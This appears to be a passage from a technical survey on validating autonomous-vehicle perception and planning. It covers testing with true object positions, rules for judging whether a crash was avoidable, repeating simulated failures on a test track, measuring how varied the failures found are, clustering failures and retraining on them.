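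*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compares two planners this way. Given the true positions of all objects in the cameras' view, a planner called PDM-Closed completed 89.7 per cent of its test drives without an at-fault collision, a rule violation, a stall or leaving the road. Diffusion Planner completed 56.8 per cent. Many of Diffusion Planner's failures would therefore happen even with a perfect detector.

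The test needs a point in the software where perception passes a list of objects to planning. End-to-end systems such as UniAD pass on thousands of learned features instead. Seyam and colleagues came close to a true-position test by building a stand-in for their search that feeds true positions to a copy of the planner. But they trained the stand-in to reproduce the real perception network's features, so it may also have learned some of that network's biases. On real images, between 60 and 67 per cent of the collisions it predicted matched collisions of the real planner, and it missed more than 40 per cent of the real planner's collisions. It is accurate enough for generating dangerous scenes, but not for deciding what caused a particular crash.

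*ROCAS* (2024) automates a different comparison. It looks for a small change to the scene that prevents the accident, and for the module whose behaviour deviated. In one accident with Apollo, slowing the other car prevented the crash, and the analysis pointed to the planner's setting for how far away to yield. In another, moving the other car by half a metre prevented the crash, and the analysis pointed to perception but found no setting to correct. Perception errors often have no such setting because they come from the network's learned weights.

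### Could anyone have avoided it?

To find out whether a crash was avoidable, a tester can replace the planner instead. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) reruns the simulation from shortly before the failure with a modified planner, and keeps only the failures that some modification avoids. Starting much earlier could change the whole course of the run, but starting late can give the wrong answer for perception failures. In the running example, if the rerun begins after the thirteenth missed image, the follower can no longer stop in time by braking at 6 metres per second squared, so the crash looks unavoidable even though the missed images caused it.

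*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) avoids this by using the simulator's true record to determine when braking became necessary. It counts a collision as preventable if that moment came at least v/6 + 0.4 seconds before contact, where v is the speed in metres per second, and the impact was not from the side or rear. At 20 metres per second, the minimum is about 3.7 seconds. Most collisions on its test routes did not count as preventable under this rule, though the rule ignores steering.

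Seyam and colleagues do allow for steering. For each attack, they searched for a path that stays on the road and, after a one-second reaction delay, keeps at least 4 metres from the attacking car. They found no such path for 15 per cent of the attacks and rejected those as unavoidable.

*Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) uses another rule, which counts a collision as avoidable if both camera and lidar detected the other road user in at least 90 per cent of the last 60 frames. For a study of perception, "detected" would have to mean that the sensors had a clear view. If it meant that the software had recognised the object, every crash caused by the software missing a car would count as unavoidable and be excluded from the results.

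The share of avoidable crashes also depends on which system is driving. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) used a language model to generate collisions and judged 39.8 per cent of them avoidable when CARLA's built-in driver controlled the vehicle, but 84.1 per cent when a learned driving system did. Comparing the vehicle with a careful human is also inconclusive, because the estimated probability that a collision is preventable depends strongly on the chosen model of the human driver (*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, 2023).

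### Did the simulator cause it?

Jannussi and colleagues' steering network failed on CARLA's images of a street but not on the street itself, which shows that a simulator can cause failures that don't occur in reality. One way to check for this is to change as little as possible about the images. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) studied driving models that seem to notice an obstacle but don't brake for it. Each test scene is paired with a copy that lacks only the obstacle, so any difference in behaviour must come from the obstacle. But the model might ignore an inserted vehicle because it looks wrong. A stricter test therefore uses a lead vehicle already in the recorded drive and changes only whether it stops or keeps going.

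A tester can also compare the network's output on a real image and on its synthetic counterpart. Agreement is reassuring, but the network may have reached the same answer for different reasons. A steering network, for example, might follow the lane markings in a photograph and an odd patch of sky in the synthetic version. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, using 96 KITTI photographs, ten image generators and three perception tasks. For each image, they searched for a small change that would shift the network's output by a set amount, and recorded which pixels had to change.

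In 426 of the 2,880 comparisons (15 per cent), the synthetic image looked faithful and the outputs agreed well, but the decisive pixels differed. The labels "faithful" and "different" came from ranking the images against each other, so 15 per cent is not the share of simulations that mislead. Agreement in output was almost unrelated to agreement in the decisive pixels. On images from two further scenes, the correlation was between −0.07 and −0.02 for all three tasks. A detector that finds the car in both the real and the synthetic image may therefore respond differently to the two when a search adds rain.

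### What "detected" means in the 95.9 per cent result

Seyam and colleagues sorted the crashes of DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end driving system, by whether the system had detected the other vehicle. They used the NeuroNCAP tests, in which a rendered vehicle is on a collision course with the tested car. DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9 per cent of the collisions, and they conclude that the main problem is planning. The figure for SparseDrive, a similar system, was 95.8 per cent. The table shows DiffusionDrive's results as percentages of all runs.

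| Other vehicle | Detected, crash | Detected, no crash | Missed, crash | Missed, no crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 6.8 | 82.9 | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Oncoming | 52.5 | 41.7 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| Crossing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All | 27.8 | 65.3 | 1.2 | 5.7 |

A vehicle counted as detected if its recall was at least 0.5, meaning that the system found it in at least half of the images taken at distances of 5 to 35 metres. Recall does not depend on when the detections came. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) approaches a stopped one and takes ten images a second, so that it moves 2 metres between images. If it detects the stopped car at 35 metres and immediately brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it stops in 33 metres, just in time. If it misses the stopped car in the first eight images and detects it at 19 metres, the same braking is too late and the cars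 collide at 47 km/h. At least half of the images between 35 and 5 metres still contain a detection, so this crash would count as a planning failure.

Seyam and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, and the share of DiffusionDrive's collisions with a detected vehicle fell only from 97.8 to 89.3 per cent. But even a threshold of 0.7 would let the car in this example miss the first four images and crash at 31 km/h. A better test would check whether the first stable detection came early enough for the car to stop or steer away.

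The stationary runs give another reason for caution. None of the runs with a missed vehicle ended in a crash, although the car would have hit the vehicle if it had done nothing. These cars may have stopped or turned early and so recorded few images at close range, where DiffusionDrive's recall was 0.91, compared with 0.84 beyond 15 metres. A car that crashes records images at close range, which raises its recall even if the detections come too late to prevent the crash.

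The recall figure could also include misplaced detections. Seyam and colleagues don't say how close a detection had to be to the true position to count. Under the lenient rule that Ljungbergh and colleagues used for these tests, an oncoming car that had drifted into the vehicle's lane would count as detected even if the system placed it 2 metres to the side, in the oncoming lane. Recall also doesn't measure errors in speed and heading.

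Ljungbergh and colleagues have stronger evidence that planning is at fault, at least for stationary vehicles. They kept the detections of UniAD and VAD but replaced each planner with a simple rule that brakes if an object is less than two seconds ahead in a 4-metre-wide corridor. With UniAD's detections, the rule crashed in 9.6 per cent of the stationary runs, while UniAD itself crashed in 34.8 per cent. With VAD's detections, the figures were 6 and 96.2 per cent. The detections must usually have been early and accurate enough to avoid a crash. But the rule crashed in every run with an oncoming or crossing vehicle, so the test provides no evidence about perception in the situations where DiffusionDrive crashed most often.

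The tests also make perception easy. They contain no rain or pedestrians, only one rigid vehicle that was clearly visible to the recording car, with no other traffic to block the view of it. Nobody searched for glare, dirt or missing pixels that would hide it. When Delecki and colleagues added heavy rain to lidar scans, tracking failed in a quarter of the scenes even with random sampling. The 95.9 per cent therefore reflects both a weak planner and a test that gives the detector few chances to fail.

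The share of crashes attributed to perception would also change if only the planner improved. DiffusionDrive missed the other vehicle and crashed in 1.2 per cent of all runs. If a perfect planner prevented every crash with a detected vehicle, only these crashes would remain, and perception would account for all of them.

### Large errors that do no harm

Perception errors that look small by common metrics can still cause crashes. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) searched for perception outputs that make a planner fail, and found some that score as benign on those metrics.

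*MTBF Model for AVs* explains why with a simple condition. When one car follows another, an error that makes the gap look larger is relevant to safety only if

perceived gap > required safe gap > true gap.

The size of a perception error matters less than whether it changes what the vehicle should do. If the required gap is 50 metres, mistaking 49 metres for 51 makes an unsafe gap appear safe, while mistaking 100 metres for 150 changes nothing because the vehicle is safe at either distance.

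The paper then estimates how often an error meets a dangerous situation:

rate of collisions = rate of severe perception errors × probability of a dangerous situation.

In 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways, cars spent 19.9 per cent of their time close behind a slower vehicle or following one that was braking. By this estimate, only a fifth of severe misses could lead to a collision. A vehicle could therefore have one severe miss in 20,000 hours and still have no more than one severe accident in 100,000 hours, which is roughly the human rate.

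Multiplying the two numbers assumes that errors are no more common in dangerous situations than elsewhere. But heavy spray can both hide the car ahead and make its driver brake. If severe misses were three times as common in dangerous situations as on average, the collision rate would triple. The model also treats every missed frame as a separate event, so it can't distinguish one long miss from many short ones.

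Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, judge each error in its own situation. Their method compares the scene the vehicle perceives with a plausible version of the true scene, for example one with a car that the camera missed but the radar found. A prediction network samples 1,000 possible futures for each scene, and each future gets a danger score based on, for instance, the time to a collision. If A is the score in the perceived scene and B the score in the plausible one, the risk of the error is

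P(B > θ, given A ≤ θ).

The threshold θ is set so that a share p of the perceived scene's futures score at or below it. If p is 0.95 and only 5 per cent of the plausible scene's futures score below θ, the risk is at least 1 − 0.05/0.95, or about 95 per cent. A missed car parked away from the planned path hardly changes the scores, so its risk is close to zero.

Researchers designed 100 perception failures by hand, including missed obstacles, false obstacles, wrong speeds and misread traffic lights, and simulated them in closed loop. Only 24 led to a collision. Their method raised the alarm in 22 of these, on average 4.7 seconds before the collision, and in 5 of the 76 harmless cases. A more cautious method, which assumes that other road users may steer towards the vehicle, caught 23 of the 24, but only a quarter of its warnings were right.

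These results depend on knowing the true scene. Antonante and colleagues made the plausible scene by adding noise to the simulator's record, with a typical position error of 0.2 metres. A vehicle on the road has no such record, so the method may be more useful for sorting the errors that a search finds in simulation than for warning a driver. The best result also lacks the statistical guarantee that the paper derives. It used p = 0.99, and at that setting the printed formula requires about 15,000 futures per scene to raise any alarm.

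### From the simulator to the test track

Even a failure that passes all these tests in simulation may not occur with a real vehicle. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports checks of some simulated failures on a test track in California. The researchers built a detailed copy of the track in a simulator and described one scenario in Scenic. A car running Apollo turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The search varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres, which happened in about 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated runs.

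Fremont and colleagues then repeated seven of the cases with a real Lincoln MKZ and a pedestrian dummy on a motor-driven platform.

| Case in simulation | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Failure 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
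| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Of the eight track runs based on simulated failures, five (62.5 per cent) were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs based on cases that were safe or marginal in simulation, 14 (93.3 per cent) were safe. The eight runs repeated only two simulated failures, and both recurred at least twice, so the study shows that simulated failures can be real but gives little idea of how many are. Most of the simulated violations that Tian and colleagues tested with a real car also recurred.

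The same case could also fail for different reasons. Fremont and colleagues replayed the recorded data to find the probable cause of each of the six unsafe runs. They attributed four to planning, one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path and one to perception. In the planning failures, Apollo kept switching between yielding and overtaking. In the perception failure, it missed the pedestrian for at least a second, which caused the only collision. Another run of that same case was unsafe because of planning. A tester who reproduces a simulated failure on the track therefore still has to check that the cause is the same.

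Some of the differences between simulation and track came from the equipment. The platform couldn't start the dummy automatically, so a person started it when a countdown ended. The simulated lidar also produced fewer points than the real one, and the simulated car turned more sharply. But Apollo varied even without these differences, taking five different paths in five simulations with identical settings, although the simulator was deterministic.

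This variation also affects the true-position test. If a crash occurs in only half of identical reruns, a single rerun with true positions would be safe half the time even if perception errors had not caused the crash. Five reruns in a row would all be safe only 3 per cent of the time, so the tester should repeat the scenario both with and without true positions.

### Correcting a cheap simulator with a few target tests

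About eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half-day to complete around 25 runs. A tester with a thousand simulated failures can therefore try very few of them on a real vehicle. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose which to try. The *target* is the system that takes more effort to test, and the *proxy* is the one that takes less. A small model trained on the target tests so far predicts how badly the target will do in a new scenario, and the proxy's results are used to correct this prediction.

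For each candidate, the method considers a group of similar scenarios. For n of them it computes both the model's predictions ŷ and the proxy's scores y, and for another k only the proxy's scores. The corrected prediction is

mean of ŷ + β × (mean of y over the k scenarios − mean of y over the n scenarios),

with β = k/(n + k) × covariance(ŷ, y)/variance(y).

If the proxy does worse in the k extra scenarios than in the n, and the two scores usually rise together, the prediction moves towards failure. If the scores are unrelated, β is close to zero and the proxy has almost no effect on the prediction. The method then tests the target in scenarios that have a high predicted risk and differ from those already tested, and retrains the model on the results.

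To test this on perception, they used real KITTI images as the target and Virtual KITTI, a synthetic copy of the same drives, as the proxy. The failure score measured how poorly the perception system covered the true vehicles. With the proxy, 24 per cent of the chosen target tests revealed a failure, compared with 14 per cent when extra predictions from the small model replaced the proxy's scores. The share of failures that the model recognised rose from 18 to 49 per cent. The share of tests that revealed the most severe failures rose only from 2 to 3 per cent.

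How much the proxy helps depends on its correlation ρ with the target. In the best case, it reduces the variance of the prediction by a factor of

1 − ρ² × k/(n + k).

For KITTI, ρ was about 0.5, so the proxy could remove at most a quarter of the variance. In a second experiment, the proxy was an open-loop replay of recorded drives and the target was a closed-loop simulation of the same drives. ρ was about 0.15, so the proxy could remove only about 2 per cent of the variance. The method found failures in 32 per cent of its tests with the proxy and 35 per cent without it, while random sampling found them in 21 to 23 per cent. The replay predicted closed-loop failures too poorly to help find more of them, although the failures found with it were slightly more varied.

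The correction makes the prediction less noisy, but it doesn't remove errors the small model learned from too few or unrepresentative target tests. The KITTI experiment confirms that a detector fails on real photographs, but it measures only the perception system's output on recorded images. A closed-loop test would still be needed to show whether the failure leads to a crash.

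## How many different failures has a search found?

A search that returns a thousand crashes may have found a thousand weaknesses or only one. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) shows that crash counts can greatly overstate the number of bugs found in ordinary software. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs to make it crash. In the study, two fuzzing tools produced 57,142 inputs that crashed a small programming utility. The researchers ran every input on 812 versions of the utility and noted which code change stopped each crash. Nine repairs stopped all but about a hundred of the crashes. One bug caused 31,103 of the crashes, and another caused two.

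Automatic rules for discarding duplicates greatly overcounted the bugs. A rule that compares which parts of the code each input reaches left 57,044 supposedly unique crashes. Another, which compares the three innermost function calls at the moment of the crash, left 595 groups, 66 times the number of bugs. About 16 per cent of those groups mixed crashes from different bugs, so a tester who kept one crash per group could have missed a rare bug. The newer of the two tools produced significantly more crashes than the older one, but not significantly more bugs.

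In ordinary software, two crashes have the same cause if one repair stops both. Testers can't apply this test to a neural network, because it has no faulty line of code to repair and retraining changes its outputs for many images at once. They therefore have to decide what makes two perception failures different before they can count them.

### Disturbance, behaviour and cause

Two counterexamples can differ in their disturbances, in what the vehicle did, or in the weakness behind the failure. In the running example, suppose that the network loses the lead car whenever the sun is low behind that car. Runs with the sun at 5 and at 6 degrees have different disturbances but the same weakness. Thick spray might hide the lead car for the same twelve images, and the follower would then behave exactly as in the low-sun runs, braking just as late and ending up just as close, but because of a different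 weakness. If low sun hides a car in the next lane instead, the vehicle may change lanes into it, which looks like a new kind of crash but comes from the same weakness as the original low-sun runs.

The same disagreements arise with real systems. *ROCAS* grouped accidents involving Apollo by root cause, and three of the groups consist of collisions at intersections. In 37 collisions, Apollo mistook a slow-moving car for a stationary object. In 36, it kept switching between overtaking and yielding, then braked too late. In two, it failed to avoid a large truck skidding on wet ground. The label "collision at an intersection" would put all 75 in one group.

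*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) gives an example of the opposite, in a network that classifies where a driver is looking. The network was not trained to recognise an eye looking at the middle centre, and this one cause led to two kinds of wrong answer, because it classified some of these images as "top centre" and others as "top left". Other images were wrongly classified as "top centre" for a different reason.

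*Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that researchers usually measure the variety of scenarios, driving commands and violations separately, and so miss how the three are related. Its search favours scenarios that activate a new causal relationship among them.

### Measuring variety against random failures

A *mode* of the failure distribution is a region where many failures lie close together, such as crashes in low sun. *Mode collapse* means that a search returns failures from only one or a few modes. To measure it, researchers first collect a sample of true failures by random simulation. They give each true failure a neighbourhood that reaches as far as its k-th nearest fellow. With M true failures and N runs from the search, they then calculate

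density = (number of pairs in which a search run lies in a true failure's neighbourhood) / (kN),

coverage = (number of neighbourhoods that contain at least one search run) / M.

Density is high when the search returns typical failures, and it can exceed 1. Coverage runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the search reaches every part of the failure distribution. Suppose k is 5, M and N are both 1,000, and a search returns the same typical failure 1,000 times. That failure lies in about five neighbourhoods, so density is about 1 but coverage is only about 0.005.

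Even a perfect sampler has a coverage of about 97 per cent. A neighbourhood stays empty if the five samples closest to its centre are all true failures, which has a probability of (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent.

The two studies below score variety of behaviour by comparing the paths and speeds of the simulated vehicles. A crash in low sun would therefore count as the same as a crash in spray if the vehicles moved identically.

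### Sampling the whole failure distribution

In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model to produce failures in proportion to how often they would naturally occur. The model generates sequences of disturbances instead of images, and takes the desired robustness value as an input. Training has four steps.

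1. Draw 10,000 sequences from the disturbance model, simulate them, and train the diffusion model on the results.
2. Ask the model for sequences with robustness values between the current threshold and failure, and simulate those.
3. Lower the threshold so that a fixed share of the new runs, half in most tasks, scores below it.
4. Retrain the model on all the runs so far that score below the threshold, and repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches failure.

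This resembles the cross-entropy method, but a diffusion model can represent far more complicated distributions than a bell curve. The training doesn't weight runs by their likelihood, so only a comparison with failures found by random sampling can show whether the model generates different failures in the right proportions.

In one of the two hardest test tasks, a spacecraft has to land on a pad while noise disturbs its measured position and tilt over 200 time steps. In the other, an F-16's automatic system has to pull the aircraft out of a dive despite noise in six measurements. Each method had 100,000 simulations per task, and the table gives averages over five repetitions. The cross-entropy method used a distribution with two peaks.

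| Task | Method | Runs that failed | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.11 | 3% |
| Lander | Cross-entropy method | 0% | – | – |
| Lander | Diffusion sampler | 67% | 0.65 | 88% |
| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.16 | 0.2% |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy method | 42% | 0.74 | 34% |
| F-16 | Diffusion sampler | 69% | 0.89 | 98% |

On the lander, AST produced more failures than the diffusion sampler (912 in every 1,000 runs, against 667), but they lay close to only 31 of the 1,000 true failures, while the diffusion sampler's lay close to 876. The lander's disturbances formed two modes, which correspond to constant errors in measured position and tilt that make it drift. If the two modes are about equally common, a search that fully explored one of them would cover about half of the distribution. AST covered about 3 per cent, so it also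 missed most of the variation within a single mode. Its coverage is low because it is designed to find the most likely failure.

AST was also unreliable on the F-16. Its failure rate had a standard deviation of 49 percentage points across the five repetitions, which suggests that it nearly always caused a failure in some repetitions and hardly ever did in others.

The lander fails about once in 1.8 million random runs, so collecting 1,000 true failures took 2 billion runs and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. Each run took only 22 milliseconds. At the truck simulator's 47 seconds a run, the same sample would take one machine about 3,000 years. None of the tasks used images, and coverage would take too long to compute for a camera-based system with such rare failures. The evidence that a diffusion sampler avoids mode collapse therefore comes from systems simple enough that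 coverage can be computed.

In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a car that crosses a four-way intersection while noise disturbs its measurements of another car's position and speed. Their sampler takes the starting situation as an input, whereas the earlier one works for only a single starting situation. The tested car always came from the south, and they trained a separate model for each road the other car might come from.

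| Other car comes from | Random runs that failed | Diffusion: failed | Diffusion: coverage | Cross-entropy: failed | Cross-entropy: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.000145% | 21.3% | 80% | 0% | – |
| North | 0.0757% | 0.48% | 90% | 1.30% | 48% |
| West | 0.00217% | 0.94% | 43% | 0.69% | 24% |
| East | 0.00925% | 1.60% | 78% | 1.38% | 38% |

The diffusion sampler's advantage over random noise depended on where the cars came from. When both came from the south, it caused collisions about 150,000 times as often as random noise, and the random sample for comparison took 707 million runs. When the other car came from the north, it caused them only about six times as often. In that case, the cross-entropy method caused more collisions than the diffusion sampler but covered barely half as much of the failure distribution. Wang and colleagues explain that a sampler has to try disturbances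 that are less certain to cause a crash to reach the less common failures. The diffusion sampler still missed more than half of the distribution when the other car came from the west.

### A grid that keeps the worst case in each cell

A search can also aim for variety directly. The bonus that Corso and colleagues added to AST's reward favoured failures far from earlier ones. *Quality-diversity search* usually divides the possible runs into cells and looks for the worst run in each. The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015).

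The tester first chooses a few features of a run, such as impact speed and the direction of the other car, and divides their ranges into a grid. The search fills some cells with random runs. It then picks a stored run, changes it slightly, simulates the result and finds the new run's cell. If that cell is empty or holds a run with a higher robustness value, the search stores the new run there. A cell that stays empty may be impossible to reach, or the search may not have reached it yet. The grid doesn't provide an estimate of how many kinds of failure remain unseen.

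Whether two failures count as different depends on the features chosen for the grid. If the grid for the running example uses impact speed and the lead car's braking strength, the low-sun crash and the spray crash fall into the same cell, and the search keeps only the more severe one. A grid of sun height and amount of spray would keep both. But if that grid had ten cells with low sun, the single low-sun weakness could fill all ten and look like ten failures.

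*DeepHyperion* (2021) used MAP-Elites to test neural networks. For images of handwritten digits, the features might be how bold and how broken the strokes are, and each cell keeps the image that the network is most likely to misclassify. *Exploring open-ended gameplay features with Micro RollerCoaster Tycoon* (2021), which applies MAP-Elites to a video game, notes that most quality-diversity methods require users to specify the features by hand. It names AURORA as an exception, which derives two features from the data. Deriving features this way saves work, but the features that vary most in the data aren't necessarily the ones that distinguish one cause of failure from another.

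Seyam and colleagues used such a grid in their search against planners, because optimising a single attack tended to produce the same failure again. Their five-by-five grid sorted attacks by the angle of approach and by the difference between the times at which the two cars reach the point of contact. Each cell kept the attack that came closest to the tested car. Six types of attack emerged, though none were specified in advance. The attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins and almost never head-on, while those on SparseDrive also included many head-on approaches and cars braking in front.

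They conclude that DiffusionDrive is particularly weak against cut-ins, because the same search found a wider mix of attacks against SparseDrive. But they kept only the closest attack from each grid. If a cut-in came within half a metre and a head-on attack in the same grid came within one metre, only the cut-in would appear in the statistics, although the planner may handle both badly. The proportions therefore show which attacks worked best, and a complete list of weaknesses would also need the other cells in each grid.

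In the KITTI experiment by Parashar and colleagues, more varied tests again revealed failures less often. Removing the two steps that spread out the tests raised the share that revealed a failure from 24 to 32 per cent, but lowered the variety score from 0.78 to 0.48 and the share of severe failures from 3 to 1 per cent. Choosing tests for variety alone gave a variety score of 0.91, but only 11 per cent of the tests revealed a failure.

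That score averages the squared distances between all pairs of failures, so it can overstate variety. If half the failures lie at one end of a range and half at the other, the score is three times what it would be if they were spread evenly along the range, even though there are only two kinds of failure. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that the results also depend on how well the chosen description of a scenario captures differences that affect behaviour.

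### Sorting the failures afterwards

Clustering sorts the failures into groups after the search ends. The tester has to choose how to represent each failure, how to measure the distance between two failures, and how many groups to allow.

Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, clustered crashes between two cars on a simulated two-lane highway. They first removed near-duplicates by comparing the cars' relative positions and speeds over the last eight time steps. About 200 crashes remained for each of two driving systems. But this comparison can separate two cut-ins that differ only slightly in sideways position. They therefore used temporal logic formulas to convert each run into a sequence of events, with one number for every time step. In the sequence

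0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999,

the other car cuts in (6), then slows down in the same lane (7), and the cars collide (999). The distance between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. An algorithm linked each crash to its nearest neighbours and looked for groups with many links inside and few to the outside. It found about 12 groups for each driving system, including unsafe lane changes and failures to brake for a slowing car.

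The number 12 depends on these choices. Replacing a cut-in with another event changes the distance by 1, while adding five uneventful steps changes it by 5, so two cut-ins with different timing can be further apart than two different manoeuvres. Humeniuk and colleagues tuned the grouping to match about 100 crashes that people had sorted into seven groups, and other people might have sorted them differently. The tested cars also received true positions, so the groups can't distinguish one perception error from another. In the running example, every late-braking crash would join the "fails to brake" group, regardless of what had hidden the lead car.

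Counting groups of crashes instead of individual crashes changed one comparison between search methods. For one of the two driving systems, an evolutionary search over starting positions found 31 per cent more crashes than choosing them at random did, but the difference in the number of groups wasn't statistically significant.

For perception, it makes more sense to cluster the images. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) compared 99 ways of doing this on six networks, including one that predicts steering angles and one that locates other cars. In the best combinations, a general-purpose image network described each image with a list of numbers, the UMAP algorithm compressed the list while keeping similar images together, and the DBSCAN algorithm turned dense regions into clusters. With DBSCAN, the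 tester doesn't have to choose the number of clusters, but must set how close together the images have to be and how many make a dense region. DBSCAN treats isolated images as noise, which could hide a rare cause of failure.

Heatmaps, which show how much each part of an image or network contributed to an answer, worked less well. If two images of faces are blurred, the network may rely on the mouth in one and the eyes in the other. Clustering by heatmap then separates the images even though blur caused both errors. Retraining the image network on pictures from the task also made the clusters worse, probably because those pictures contained none of the causes the clusters were supposed to separate.

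### Does a cluster have one cause?

To check the clusters, Attaoui and colleagues created failures with known causes. They took images that a network had classified correctly and added blur, noise, darkness or another fault until the network made an error. A cluster's *purity* is the largest share of its images with the same added fault. One of the best combinations reached an average purity of 94.3 per cent, and 96.7 per cent of the faults had a cluster in which at least nine images in ten showed that fault. Average purity was between 93 and nearly 100 per cent for five networks, but only 80 per cent for the network that detects unattended children in cars. They report that the best methods also found faults that made up less than a tenth of the failing images.

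These faults were easier to recognise than many real causes. Blur and darkness change the whole picture, whereas a network may miss a car because of an unusual angle that a general-purpose image network hardly detects. The calculation also leaves out clusters that contain only the network's original errors, whose causes nobody knows.

For those, an engineer has to look at the images. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) recommends inspecting a subset of each cluster. Attaoui and colleagues report that analysts in a user study identified the causes correctly from five random images per cluster. Five images are enough to recognise the main cause but not to rule out another. If a tenth of a cluster has a different cause, five random images will miss it 59 per cent of the time.

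In a simulator, the engineer can test a suspected cause more strictly by changing it and running the scenes again. If she suspects low sun, she can raise the sun in every run of the cluster and change nothing else. Runs that still crash have at least one other sufficient cause.

She can also keep the suspected cause and vary everything else. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this for Autoware. A language model first describes how a crash happened, for example that another road user blocked the vehicle's route and the vehicle didn't slow down. It then proposes variants that keep this conflict but change the weather or positions. Fixed rules turn the proposals into simulator files, and people review the results to decide whether the same mechanism recurred. In one case, a language model given only the label "collision" produced a scenario in which the vehicle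 ran a red light instead.

Compared with a language model working alone, the method raised the share of variants that clearly preserved the mechanism by 6.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. When Cao and colleagues also counted borderline cases, in which the same conflict arose but its outcome was milder, the gain was 10.6 points and statistically significant. The human judges had incomplete evidence for some cases, so this test reduces the guesswork about causes but doesn't remove it.

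### Describing a group of failures with a rule

A short rule describing what causes a failure is more useful to an engineer than many examples of similar crashes. Corso (2021), in *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, searched for such rules in the form of signal temporal logic formulas that describe the disturbances leading to failure. He used genetic programming, an evolutionary algorithm that changes and recombines pieces of formulas.

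In the running example, such a search might return "the lead car brakes, and the network misses it for the next 1.2 seconds". This formula is correct but only restates how the crash happens. A more useful formula would be "the lead car brakes while the sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon behind it", because it includes a triggering condition. The search can find such a formula only if the sun's height is one of the disturbances it varies.

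An engineer can test a rule by simulating new runs that satisfy it and counting how many fail. She should also check how many of the known failures it describes, since a rule can be right every time it applies and still miss most of them. Wang and colleagues object that this approach concentrates on the most likely failures and generally misses the variety among the rest. Clustering the failures first, then looking for one rule per cluster, would reduce this problem. Attaoui and colleagues suggest a similar combination for images, using their earlier tool SEDE, which derives expressions for what a group of failing images has in common.

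An engineer who knows the circumstance behind a cluster can ask how often it occurs and how much harm it does. Neither depends on the number of crashes in the cluster. Attaoui and colleagues give the example of a bag on a child seat, which may be very common but only causes a false alarm. A misread gaze, by contrast, may keep the car from detecting that its driver isn't watching the road.

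## Does retraining on the failures found make the vehicle safer?

An engineer who knows that a network misses the lead car in low sun usually has to retrain it on data that include low sun. In the studies below, retraining removed from almost none to about two thirds of the failures, and it sometimes made the system worse elsewhere. The recent results for cars come from retraining the planner, so they don't show that a network now detects cars it used to miss.

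### From failures to training data

The usual cycle is to search for failures, diagnose their causes, retrain on added data and test again. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) automated much of this cycle for an object detector. Its program generates pictures that the detector misclassifies and stores information about each one in an *error table*. In the running example, a row might give the height of the sun and the colour and distance of the lead car. If the sun is below 10 degrees in most rows, the engineer can suspect that low sun may be a cause and generate more pictures with it.

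*VERIFAI* (2019), the paper on the Berkeley toolkit, gives three ways to choose the pictures added for retraining. The engineer can draw rows from the table at random, take the rows that most resemble each other, or use a statistical method to find how the failures vary and generate new ones that vary in the same ways. Random rows cover more weaknesses than similar rows, which concentrate the training on one. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, suggest giving priority to errors that affect the whole vehicle.

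Each picture added to the training set also needs a right answer. For a detector, the simulator supplies the true position of every car. For a planner, the right answer is a path the vehicle should have driven. A run that ended in a crash doesn't contain such a path, so someone has to compute it.

### Redesigning a taxiing system

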